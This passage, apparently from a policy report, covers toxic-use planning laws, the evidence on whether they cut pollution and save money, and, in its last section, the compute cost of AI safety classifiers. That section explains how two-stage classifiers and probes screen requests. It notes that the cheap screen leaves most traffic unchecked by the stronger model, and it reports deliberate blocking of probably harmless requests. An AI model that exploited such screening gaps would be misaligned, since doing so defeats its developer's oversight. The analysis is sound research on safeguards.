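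Bennear examined data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, including their total releases, how many chemicals they reported, and whether they practiced source reduction, which means preventing waste instead of treating it afterwards. Plants under planning laws had larger falls in releases and were more likely to practice source reduction. The extra source reduction makes it more plausible that planning caused the larger falls, since better filters or shrinking production would otherwise have been likelier causes.

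Plants under planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere, according to an earlier book chapter by Bennear that Coglianese and Nash cite in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) report that manufacturing plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003 released an average of about 197,000 pounds a year. If Bennear's figure is also yearly, it is about 30% of that average. But the two samples contain different plants, and a few very large polluters can dominate any average in pounds.

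The comparison works only if plants in both groups of states would have followed similar paths without the laws. They may not have, because states do not adopt planning laws at random. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in a paper collected in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), examined 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. They studied why the margin by which plants that cut their releases outnumbered plants that increased them varied between states. The most influential factor was how many people in the state belonged to conservation groups. States with many such members are probably also more likely to pass planning laws, so public pressure might have produced some of the gains in Bennear's comparison even without the laws.

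Many plants estimate the releases they report to the inventory instead of measuring them, and their methods differ. A plant can also stop reporting a chemical once its use falls below a threshold, so a small cut in use can look like a drop to zero releases.

Coglianese and Nash set Bennear's result beside three other studies of attempts to change how firms manage pollution:

- EPA started a voluntary program for metal finishers in 1998 and measured their progress from 1992. Many of the improvements came before the program existed, as many of the Massachusetts savings came before the first plans.
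- An EPA effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston did improve the water, but inspections and enforcement played a major part.
- Manufacturers whose customers had made them adopt environmental management systems reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer leaks, but no significant difference on other measures.

Coglianese and Nash conclude from this mixed record that such strategies should be used more but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

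### State programs that did not require plans

Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, studied a wider group of state pollution prevention programs in two working papers, the second with Samuel Kapon. States offered free technical advice, seminars, grants or awards, and some charged filing fees or penalized plants that failed to report. Bui and Kapon distinguish six kinds of program, but none is a requirement to write a plan. Their results therefore cannot isolate the effect of planning, though they do show what states achieved without ordering plants to pollute less.

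Twenty-seven states had a program by October 1990, and 48 had one by May 1991. Bui and Kapon used the differences in starting dates to estimate the programs' effect on 6,486 plants. Average releases were 31% lower after a state adopted a program than before, but most of that fall would have happened anyway. After allowing for national trends and other factors, Bui and Kapon estimated that the programs reduced releases by 11–15%. Their main estimates are 11% for all the chemicals studied and almost 18% for those the federal Clean Air Act did not regulate. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each state had adopted its program a year or more early, and found no effect, as expected.

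The effect was much larger in states that adopted programs before 1990, at 28% for all chemicals, but this estimate rests on little data. The data begin in 1988, when most of these states already had programs, so only the states that adopted in 1989 have data from before adoption, and only for one year. For states that adopted after 1990, the estimate is a 9% fall, but the margin of error is wide enough to include both no effect and an effect as large as in the early states.

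Technical assistance was the most consistently effective program for chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act, cutting releases by about 20%. This agrees with Reibstein's finding that Massachusetts companies did better after state engineers visited them. Filing fees were associated with a 22% rise in reported releases, and penalties for not reporting with a 23% fall. Bui and Kapon suspect that plants were responding to what regulators could check. If so, some of the change may have been in the reports rather than in the pollution.

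Plants also seem to have learned from others in their industry. Bui and Kapon calculated, for each plant, what share of its industry in other states had access to advice or seminars. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with releases about 10% lower, and about 18% lower in late-adopting states. Estimates this large are hard to take literally, since they could also reflect anything else that affected some industries more than others. But if plants did copy each other across state lines, the plants in Bennear's comparison group also benefited from planning laws, and her method would understate what the laws achieved.

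An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011), reached a similar estimate for state programs, 11.5–12.4%. It also attributed a 65–76% cut in releases to the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, but the act applied everywhere at once, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. The later version drops the federal estimate and instead examines federal grants to states, finding that each $100,000 reduced a plant's average releases by 1–1.5%.

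### Which changes cut releases

A law that makes plants look for changes will do little if the changes don't work. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (2015), Ranson, Cox and colleagues tested whether they do, using 334,000 source reduction projects that 21,550 plants reported between 1991 and 2012. Most of the team worked at Abt Associates, the firm that had surveyed Massachusetts factories, and EPA paid for the research.

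The study compared releases of each chemical that a project targeted with releases of the plant's other chemicals, which should rise and fall with its production. It also compared them with releases of the same chemical at other plants in the industry, which should reflect new rules and technology. Releases of the targeted chemical fell by 16% in the year of the project under the first comparison and by 9% under the second. The gap may arise because some plants swapped one listed chemical for another. A swap raises releases of the untargeted chemical, so the first comparison would overstate the project's benefit.

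The type of project mattered a great deal:

| Type of project | Change in releases of the targeted chemical |
|---|---|
| Changing raw materials | −20% |
| Changing how parts are cleaned and degreased | −15% |
| Changing the product | −13% |
| Better maintenance, scheduling and record keeping | About −5% |
| Better control of inventory | No detectable effect |

These figures come from the comparison within each plant. The other comparison gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

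The least effective measures are generally the easiest to carry out, while changes to materials and products appear to take more work and money. Ranson and colleagues sum this up as "you get what you pay for". If they are right, a plant that adopts only the cheap ideas in its plan may cut pollution very little. A change that costs more at the start can still be profitable, as Acushnet Rubber's replacement for methylene chloride was. But Ranson and colleagues did not measure the costs or savings of any project, so they cannot say how many of the effective projects paid for themselves.

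The national studies agree on the direction of the effect, but each measures something different:

| Study | What it tests | Extra fall in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Bennear | Planning laws in 14 states | Nearly 60,000 pounds per plant, in her earlier chapter |
| Bui | State prevention programs of all kinds | 11.5–12.4% |
| Bui and Kapon | The same, with learning between states estimated separately | 11–15% |
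| Ranson and colleagues | Single projects, whatever prompted them | 9–16%, for the targeted chemical only |

Bennear's work suggests that planning laws led to more projects, and Ranson and colleagues found that the average project reduced pollution. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that the laws reduced pollution.

### Why the effect of a planning law might fade

In the Massachusetts survey, factories found new options much less often after their second plan. Similarly, Kraft, Abel and Stephan note that most of the reductions in releases reported to the national inventory came in its first five years. Both patterns fit the idea that each plant has a limited number of easy savings and finds most of them in its first careful search.

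The evidence is mixed on how long a single project's effect lasts. Ranson and colleagues found that releases stayed lower for at least five years, but they cite earlier research in which the reduction disappeared within five. Even if projects last, the effect of a planning law can fade when measured against other states. A plant that fits a lid to its solvent tank in 1994 still loses less solvent in 2004. But if it finds nothing else to do, and plants in other states fit lids in the meantime, the difference between them disappears.

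A shrinking gap between states does not prove that plants that do planning have run out of ideas. Plants in other states may have caught up by copying them, as Bui and Kapon's results on learning within industries suggest. New federal rules may have forced every plant to make the same change. Managers may also have stopped searching seriously once planning became routine, and so missed worthwhile options.

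These causes have different implications for the law. If plants have run out of easy savings, repeated planning mostly wastes their money, and the state could require a plan once and again only when technology changes. If managers have stopped looking, the state needs better plans or outside engineers. If other plants have caught up, the law did more good than a comparison between states can show. The survey answers support the first explanation for Massachusetts, though a planner who no longer looks hard would also report finding little.

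### Whether plants outside Massachusetts saved money

A plant can reduce its releases even if every change it makes loses money. Coglianese and Nash explain that information from planning can change what a firm does either by showing managers how to reduce their potential liabilities or by reaching outsiders who then put pressure on the firm. A firm that gives in to pressure from its neighbors may be avoiding a worse outcome, but it has not necessarily saved money.

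The success of technical assistance is the strongest hint that plants had overlooked some profitable changes. Free advice makes changes easier to find but does not oblige a plant to make them. If releases fall after such advice, some plants presumably learned of changes they wanted to make, though they may have wanted to protect their workers' health or satisfy a regulator rather than to save money.

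New Jersey also has a planning law. The state's Department of Environmental Protection, which runs the program, says in *P2 Planning* that New Jersey plants that have carried out pollution prevention "have already realized positive returns on their investment". It gives no amount and mentions "several studies" of businesses without naming them. It also does not say how many New Jersey plants gained or whether the returns cover the cost of planning.

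New Jersey's claim also covers only plants that carried out prevention measures. A plant that paid for a plan and found nothing worth doing would not count against it. The Massachusetts surveys show how much this can matter, since a much larger share of respondents cited cost savings from their projects than reported a clear fall in operating costs. New Jersey's claim could therefore be true even if planning lost money for most of the plants that had to do it.

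### Ontario adopts the model and repeals it

Ontario copied the Massachusetts approach in its Toxics Reduction Act of 2009. Factories had to track their use of listed chemicals and write plans for reducing it, and a licensed planner had to certify each plan. As in Massachusetts, factories could choose whether to carry out their plans.

In 2019 Ontario passed a law repealing the act from the end of 2021. The government argued that the planning duty burdened business and overlapped with the federal Chemicals Management Plan, under which Canada assesses and regulates individual chemicals. Environmental groups replied that the federal program does not make each factory look for ways to use less of those chemicals.

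Both points can be true, and neither shows whether factories saved money. A planning law can save some factories money and still be unpopular with the rest, which pay for a plan and find few savings. Whether factories kept planning after the repeal would be better evidence than the repeal itself. A firm that found planning profitable would have a reason to continue without the law, while one that stopped at once probably thought further plans weren't worth the cost.

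### Nash on nanomaterials

Jennifer Nash, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, asked in her 2012 paper whether TURA could serve as a model for regulating nanomaterials, which are engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter and can behave in new ways at that size. More than 1,300 products already contained them, but scientists knew little about their health effects. Some carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibers in size and shape.

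Nash begins the case for TURA with federal law's failure to produce information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could order companies to test a chemical only if it first showed that the chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk", which was hard to do without test results. Since 1976, EPA had required testing for about 200 of more than 80,000 chemicals. It also asked companies to volunteer information on nanomaterials. By the end of 2008, 29 companies had done so, covering about a tenth of the nanomaterials on the market, and few of them addressed toxicity.

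TURA requires less proof before it applies. Anyone can ask the state to list a substance, and a board of scientists judges its inherent hazard, using studies of similar substances and professional judgment where data are missing. The board does not have to estimate the probability of harm or weigh costs against benefits. If the state listed carbon nanotubes, companies above the size and quantity thresholds would have to report how much they used and where, and study the alternatives. The state would learn which firms to watch, and its engineers could advise them on safe handling. Nash cites a survey in which many Massachusetts nanotechnology firms said they lacked such information.

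This would not show how dangerous nanotubes are, because TURA does not require firms to test anything. It would also miss much of the industry, because the law exempts firms with fewer than ten full-time employees and leaves out universities and research laboratories, where much of the development takes place.

Nash also identifies a conflict between the purpose of the planning and the firms' business. A rubber factory can stop using a solvent and still sell the same seals, but a company that makes nanotubes has nothing to sell without them. For such a company, Nash writes, planning "could be an empty exercise".

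Frontier developers have a similar problem. A model's skill at biology or at finding flaws in software is part of what customers pay for, but it could also make the model dangerous. Developers would be about as reluctant to reduce that skill as a nanotube manufacturer would be to make fewer nanotubes. The new AI laws partly avoid this problem because developers have to explain how they will control a dangerous capability, not whether they could do without it.

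In this respect the AI laws are more like a 2007 ordinance in Berkeley, California, which Nash contrasts with TURA. Berkeley required firms using nanoparticles to tell the city how they would handle, monitor, contain and dispose of them safely. A firm can do this without threatening its own product, but its attention goes to containment, which usually costs money, rather than to looking for cheaper ways of working, which produced the savings in Massachusetts.

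## Why firms overlook profitable changes

A planning mandate can leave a firm better off only if the firm has been overlooking savings. Many economists doubt that firms overlook much. They often compare such savings to a $10 bill on the ground, which somebody would already have picked up. Likewise, a factory that competes for customers should have found any profitable way to waste less solvent long before a legislature required it to look for one.

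### The 1995 dispute

Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that firms miss many profitable changes because managers have incomplete information, limited attention, and interests that don't always match the firm's. They also saw most pollution as a kind of waste. A factory pays for a material, fails to turn it into product, and then pays again to store and dispose of it. A strict but well-designed rule could therefore push firms into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Economists call this claim the Porter hypothesis.

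Dow Chemical, for example, had to close some wastewater ponds under federal and state rules. It spent $250,000 redesigning the process that fed the ponds, which saved it $2.4 million a year.

INFORM, an environmental research group, studied 181 waste-prevention measures at 29 chemical plants. Only one of the measures raised a plant's costs overall. INFORM had payback data for 38 of them, and nearly two-thirds of those recovered the investment within six months. These returns are striking, but the plants had chosen to carry out the measures, and plants rarely choose measures they expect to lose money on. The count leaves out the ideas that plants considered and rejected.

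Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such cases are exceptions and that environmental protection generally has a net cost. Regulation covers hundreds of thousands of American firms, so anyone who looks for a few that gained from it will find them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarizes two of their strongest points. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company. The Commerce Department estimated that the country spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and that the offsetting savings were less than $2 billion.

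Porter and van der Linde object to evidence of this kind because the benefits of a better process are harder to record than the costs of a filter or a treatment plant. The objection is fair, but the benefits would have to be more than fifty times the recorded figure to cover the spending. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Dow could save $2.4 million on one redesign and still spend far more on everything else the rules required.

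Most of Porter and van der Linde's examples involve rules that required firms to achieve a result. Raytheon, for instance, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but they found a reusable cleaner that cut operating costs. A planning mandate puts much less pressure on firms. Porter and van der Linde thought lax rules produce less innovation than strict ones because a firm can satisfy them with small adjustments. But they also expected large benefits from rules that only make firms gather information, and this milder part of their argument fits TURA.

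### What later reviews found

Researchers have since split the Porter hypothesis into three versions. The weak version holds that environmental rules lead firms to innovate. The narrow version holds that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. Only the strong version implies that firms end up better off, because it holds that innovation prompted by the rules often more than repays their cost.

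*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) found support for the weak version of the hypothesis but mixed results for the strong version. Most of the older studies it reviewed linked regulation to lower productivity, but some later ones found the opposite. One found that oil refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air rules.

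The most complete test in their review covers more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Paul Lanoie, who co-wrote the review, ran the test with other colleagues. Companies that faced stricter rules innovated more, and the innovation improved their business performance, but the gains offset only part of the direct cost of the rules.

That test may have missed gains that take years to appear. In an earlier study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, Lanoie and others found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but by the third and fourth years gains had more than made up for the loss.

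Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states or countries than in studies of firms or plants. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that regulation saves the regulated firm money, because a country can gain when efficient firms replace inefficient ones, even if no firm finds a saving. Cohen and Tubb still consider their results consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis at the country level.

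Neither side of the 1995 dispute has won outright. Regulation does not usually pay for itself, but Palmer and colleagues' critics can cite many studies in which it did little measurable harm to firms. These reviews also cover environmental rules of every kind, and for most of those rules compliance is the main expense. TURA requires a factory to pay only for its plan and fees, so a fairly small saving is enough to make planning profitable.

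### Why a saving goes unnoticed

Factories often book the cost of waste as general overhead, which hides it from the people who could reduce it. Acushnet Rubber's solvent bill, for example, was only a fifth of what the company saved by giving up the solvent.

Firms can reject profitable changes when they treat waste disposal as overhead. Suppose a factory spends $200,000 a year on waste disposal and splits the bill equally between two production lines, although line A produces 80% of the waste. Line A's manager could halve the line's waste by spending $50,000 a year. This would cut the factory's disposal bill by $80,000, for a net gain of $30,000. But line A pays only half of the bill, so its own accounts would show a saving of $40,000 and a net loss of $10,000, and the manager would reject the change. TURA addresses this problem directly by requiring factories to trace their chemicals through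 each production unit.

Other savings are easy to find, but nobody has time to look for them. The Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights program, which Acushnet joined, asked companies to examine all their uses of electricity and advised them in return. Porter and van der Linde report that nearly 80% of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, and that companies carried them out only after joining. A two-year payback is roughly a 50% yearly return, which few managers would turn down if they knew about it. Ambec and colleagues describe models in which managers keep postponing such work because the effort comes now and the savings come later. A legal deadline for a plan may help reduce this delay.

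Small firms have even less time to look for profitable changes. In Canada's Enviroclub program, groups of 10 to 15 small and medium-sized firms attend four days of workshops, and each firm gets 90 hours of a consultant's time. Ambec and colleagues report that all of the first 187 projects made money. This is partly because the program has each firm carry out a profitable project, but the result still suggests that consultants had little trouble finding one.

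Sometimes an employee knows about a saving but has no reason to mention it. Ambec and colleagues review one model in which managers exaggerate what a cleaner technology would cost and keep part of the difference for themselves, for instance as an easier budget. In this model, a rule requiring the change makes it harder for managers to exaggerate, and the firm can gain even after paying to comply.

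Whether a company finds savings also depends on whom it asks. Porter and van der Linde cite a study of ten makers of printed circuit boards, in which pollution control staff started 13 of the 33 major process changes, and 12 of those 13 cut costs. A company that consulted only its production engineers might have missed them. TURA guards against this by requiring factories to invite suggestions from all employees.

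Competition can also discourage firms from searching for profitable changes. If rivals will copy whatever a firm discovers, the firm pays for the whole search but keeps only part of the benefit, so every firm may wait for another to go first. Ambec and colleagues describe models in which a rule that makes all firms move at once leaves the whole industry better off.

Some apparent savings do not exist once all the costs are counted. A new cleaning product may cost less than the old solvent but take longer to use or spoil some of the parts. In the 1997 Massachusetts survey, labor costs rose at far more factories than they fell. A simple payback figure can also leave out the cost of engineers' time. If a team spends a year saving $50,000 on waste when it could have earned $80,000 by improving a product, the project has cost the company $30,000.

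Porter and van der Linde doubt that environmental projects often crowd out better ones, because so few companies have examined environmental projects closely. They may be right about companies in 1995. But if a manager has already rejected a change for good reasons, a plan can only confirm that decision, at added cost to the firm.

### How earlier laws made waste expensive

Waste costs a factory very little if it is allowed to pour the waste into a river. By the time Massachusetts passed TURA, federal rules controlled how factories stored and disposed of hazardous waste. Under the Superfund law of 1980, a company could also have to pay to clean up a dump that had taken its waste many years earlier. INFORM investigated why chemical plants had acted to prevent waste and found that disposal costs were the most common reason, followed by environmental regulation.

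Three of Porter and van der Linde's cases show how much of a saving can depend on earlier law:

- A 3M plant spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with water in its coating for tablets. It saved $15,000 a year on solvent, so on materials alone it would have waited four years to get its money back. But the change also spared it $180,000 of pollution control equipment, which put it $120,000 ahead at once.
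- Robbins, a Massachusetts jewelry company, faced closure for breaking its wastewater permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purifies and reuses its water, when a treatment plant that merely satisfied the rules would have cost about $500,000. The new system also saved over $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees.
- The Tobyhanna Army Depot cut its hazardous waste by 82% and saved over $550,000 in disposal costs, compared with $400,000 in buying and handling materials.

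Part of the credit for such savings belongs to laws other than the planning law. Disposal rules and cleanup liability made factories pay for harm that had previously fallen on their neighbors, so part of the external benefit of cutting waste became a saving for the factories. Planning then helped them find that saving. Without the earlier laws, more of the changes listed in the same plans would have lost money.

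### When a search is worth its cost

A search costs money whether or not it finds anything. Let K be the cost of the search, p the chance that it finds a worthwhile measure, and V the measure's value to the firm minus the cost of carrying it out. A firm that estimates these numbers correctly will search unprompted only if p × V is greater than K.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the example of a firm with a 10% chance of finding a process that would save it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that.

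A first TURA plan cost the average factory about $9,800. Suppose a factory that writes a plan has a one in four chance of finding a worthwhile measure, which is close to the share of surveyed factories that reported a clear saving. A factory would then search voluntarily only if it expected the measure to be worth more than $39,200. The table shows what happens when the law makes 100 such factories write plans.

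| | If a find is worth $30,000 | If a find is worth $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a search | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Would a well-informed factory search unprompted? | No | Yes |
| Cost of 100 plans | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| Value of the 25 finds | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Net result for the 100 factories | −$230,000 | +$520,000 |

If each find is worth $30,000, the factories were right not to search, and the law costs them an average of $2,300 each. The 75 that find nothing lose $9,800 each. The 25 that find something still come out $20,200 ahead, and they could truthfully tell a legislative committee that planning had saved them money.

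If a profitable change is worth $60,000, planning pays on average, but well-informed factories would have planned without a law. The mandate makes a difference only if managers had misjudged their chances of finding such a change or had no personal reason to look. For example, a manager who put the chance at 10% would value the search at $6,000, less than it would cost, and decide against it.

The cost of searching cannot by itself explain how a planning mandate would make firms better off on average. If firms had correctly judged their odds of finding savings, forcing them to search would lose them money. An average gain requires either the kind of mistakes and conflicting incentives that Porter and van der Linde described, or an industry in which firms hold back because rivals would copy them.

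A mandate that loses money for firms can still be good policy. If each $30,000 find also prevents $20,000 of harm to people outside the factory, the 25 finds prevent $500,000 of harm. After subtracting the factories' loss of $230,000, society is $270,000 better off.

Free advice lowers the cost of searching for savings. If state engineers reduced a factory's own search cost to $5,000, a search worth $7,500 would become attractive without any mandate. The public would have to pay the engineers, but an engineer who has seen the same process in twenty plants can probably search it more cheaply than a factory starting from scratch. This may be why technical assistance did well in both the Massachusetts and national studies.

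In the model, repeated planning also becomes hard to justify once the factory has found its easy savings. An update cost about $5,700, so if the chance of finding another saving has dropped to 5%, that saving would have to be worth $114,000 for the search to break even.

Finally, suppose a plan identifies a sealed cleaning machine that would cost the factory $15,000 a year more than it saves, but would spare the neighbors $200,000 of harm. The factory would not adopt it, or any other measure that loses money. Better accounts and more attentive managers would not change this decision, because it is the right one for the factory. To get the machine installed, the state would have to require it, subsidize it, or charge the factory more than $15,000 a year for the pollution.

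### A field experiment with brick kilns

The firms in case studies of overlooked savings usually volunteered, so they may have been about to change anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which firms are offered help.

*Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution From Informal Brick Kilns* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 276 coal-burning kilns in Bangladesh. All were zigzag kilns, which use less fuel than older types if their owners build and run them correctly. Most owners do not, according to J-PAL's *Training brick manufacturers to reduce emissions in Bangladesh*.

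*Productivity gains and work conditions in coercive labor markets*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the researchers listed 410 zigzag kilns with the help of owners' associations in six districts. They randomly assigned kilns to groups within each district and level of brick quality, so that the groups would start out alike.

The researchers then taught owners and workers a few cheap practices. Down To Earth's *Bangladesh’s brick kilns find a shockingly simple path to going green* lists changes to how workers feed the fuel, insulate the kiln and stack the bricks, and incentives for them. None of this required new capital investment, as Brooks, Biswas and colleagues (2024) noted in an earlier draft.

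Sixty-five percent of the kilns that received the training adopted the practices. Energy use fell by an average of 10.5% across all the kilns assigned to the training, including those that did not adopt the practices. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 171 metric tons per kiln per year.

The Optimist Daily reports that fuel use fell by 23% at kilns that made the changes, compared with the 10.5% average. That average includes kilns that did not adopt the changes, but this explains only part of the difference. If those kilns saved nothing, the 65% that adopted would have saved about 16% on average. Some kilns in the comparison group may also have adopted the practices, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

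The Optimist Daily reports that the owners saved close to $40,000 a season on coal. Boston University, where Brooks works, puts the cost of the emission cuts at $2.85 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $490 per kiln per year. Even if the savings figure is several times too high, the owners had been overlooking a lot of money. The bricks were also better. When the researchers returned a year later, more kilns were using the practices than before, so hidden costs evidently had not wiped out the gain.

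The public also gained. Brooks and colleagues value each ton of carbon dioxide avoided at $185, so the reduction is worth about $31,600 per kiln per year. The practices were therefore the kind of win-win discovery that Palmer and colleagues considered rare.

But researchers, not the kiln owners, developed these practices. J-PAL describes how they tested several other methods before developing these with an engineering consultancy, Greentech Knowledge Solutions. Hundreds of kilns could then use the result of that one search. A planning mandate would have required each owner to search alone, and an owner who had never seen a well-run zigzag kiln might have written a useless plan. The trial is strong evidence that firms overlook profitable changes, but it favors free expert advice over compulsory planning as a way to reveal them.

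Generalizing from these kilns to better-run companies is also risky. The kilns are informal businesses in an industry that, according to Brooks, has seen little innovation. A large manufacturer with its own engineers has probably found more of its savings already.

Saving on fuel can also lead a firm to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If a kiln burned 10.5% less coal per brick and its owner then fired 12% more bricks, the owner would earn more, but the kiln would burn about as much coal and emit about as much smoke as before. Massachusetts factories likewise became more efficient with toxic chemicals while their total reported use barely changed, though their production probably grew for reasons other than these savings.

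### How far private and public interests must coincide

Coglianese and Lazer use a similar model to work out what a law has to require. They ask whether a firm expects planning to pay, and whether it would gain by carrying out the plan once it has one. The answers give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Would carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require |
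|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | No | Yes | Planning |
| C | Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| D | No | No | Both |

TURA is based on the assumption that Scenario B holds. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of factories had carried out at least some of the projects they identified through planning. This is consistent with Scenario B, but a factory that fitted one lid and rejected ten expensive measures would also count towards the 80%.

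TURA plans are confidential, so neighbors cannot use them to pressure a factory. This strengthens the case that factories acted on their plans for their own reasons, though the public could still see federal data on their releases.

Scenario B requires private and public interests to overlap heavily. Coglianese and Lazer think Scenario D is probably the most common, and give food safety as an example. A meat plant has some reason to keep its products clean, because customers avoid companies known to make people ill. But it is hard to trace an illness back to one plant, so the plant faces only some of the consequences of its mistakes. Federal rules therefore require meat plants to make plans and follow them. California's SB 53 requires the same of the largest AI developers.

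Requiring firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from looking for profitable changes. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change that would earn it $1 million, and a 10% chance of finding one that the regulator would force it to make at a cost of $2 million. On average, the firm loses $100,000 by looking, before counting the cost of the search, so it would rather not look. If it has to look, it has a reason to hide what it finds. TURA avoids this problem by letting each factory decide whether to carry out its plan.

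A regulator in Scenario D must therefore be able to judge whether a firm has searched honestly, as well as whether it has kept its promises. This takes expertise that governments often lack. The US Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every meat plant it regulates, but a 2002 report by Congress's General Accounting Office, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, found that these inspectors typically did not know enough about microbes to evaluate a plant's safety plan.

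## Safety classifiers: a computing cost that has been falling

Safety classifiers are the main AI safety measure with the easiest costs to estimate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published how much computing its classifiers use and how often they block requests.

### What happens to a request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to guard a model with two classifiers. The first reads a user's request before the model answers, and the system blocks the request if it scores as dangerous. The second scores the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can stop it midway. The researchers trained both on examples that language models had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

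Each classifier is a language model, usually a smaller one, so it adds computation for every token. The developer pays for this on all its traffic, although very few users ask for anything dangerous.

The system also blocks some harmless requests. A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks a request. A nurse treating a poisoning and a would-be poisoner may ask nearly the same question, so a cut-off that stops the poisoner will sometimes stop the nurse. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin".

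### How the computing cost fell

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype was much too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

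*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then redesigned the system. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more computing.

They then added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, that takes less compute to run. It checks all traffic first and passes about 10% to the larger one. A suspicious request now gets a second check instead of a refusal, so the smaller classifier can flag many harmless requests without annoying users.

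The last change reused work the model had already done. As a model processes text, it produces many internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier.

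| Anthropic's system | Computing used (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% overhead on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's larger models. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for newer models, including Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

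The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample, with a different model and constitution. The fairer comparison in the table shows a drop of about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the one before it.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chip design, objects that each of these savings comes with a loss elsewhere, because the stronger classifier never checks what the low-compute screen lets through. This is a weakness in principle, but in Anthropic's tests, people hired to break the safeguards found serious failures less often in the final system than in any earlier one.

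### Google and OpenAI

Google reached a similar design. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), checking every request with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the running cost. The paper tests a probe that passes requests to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe's score is uncertain. On requests related to cyberattacks, this combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. If checking every request with Flash alone doubled the running cost, the combination would add about 2%. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

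*Exstill* reports that OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what a larger one should examine. But OpenAI's total spending on checks may be rising even if each check costs less, because it is running more of them. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all the work the model does with outside tools, looking for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this came "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

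### What the overhead comes to in dollars

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models, before any classifiers, and earns $2 billion from them. These are invented round numbers. Suppose also that it loses the revenue from each wrongly blocked request and nothing more. Anthropic's published percentages then give these yearly costs:

| | First system (2025) | Latest system (2026) |
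|---|---|---|
| Added computing | $237 million | $10 million |
| Revenue lost to blocked requests | $7.6 million | $1 million |
| Total | $244.6 million | $11 million |

The developer's cost falls by more than 95%, nearly all of it because computing gets cheaper. The revenue figures are the weaker part of the estimate, because a customer who is refused repeatedly may move all of their work to a competitor. If each blocked request cost the developer ten times its revenue, the losses would be $76 million and $10 million, and in the latest system they would equal the cost of computing.

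The table also omits staff costs. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Fifty such people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, more than twice the total for the latest system.

### Stronger models and more blocked requests

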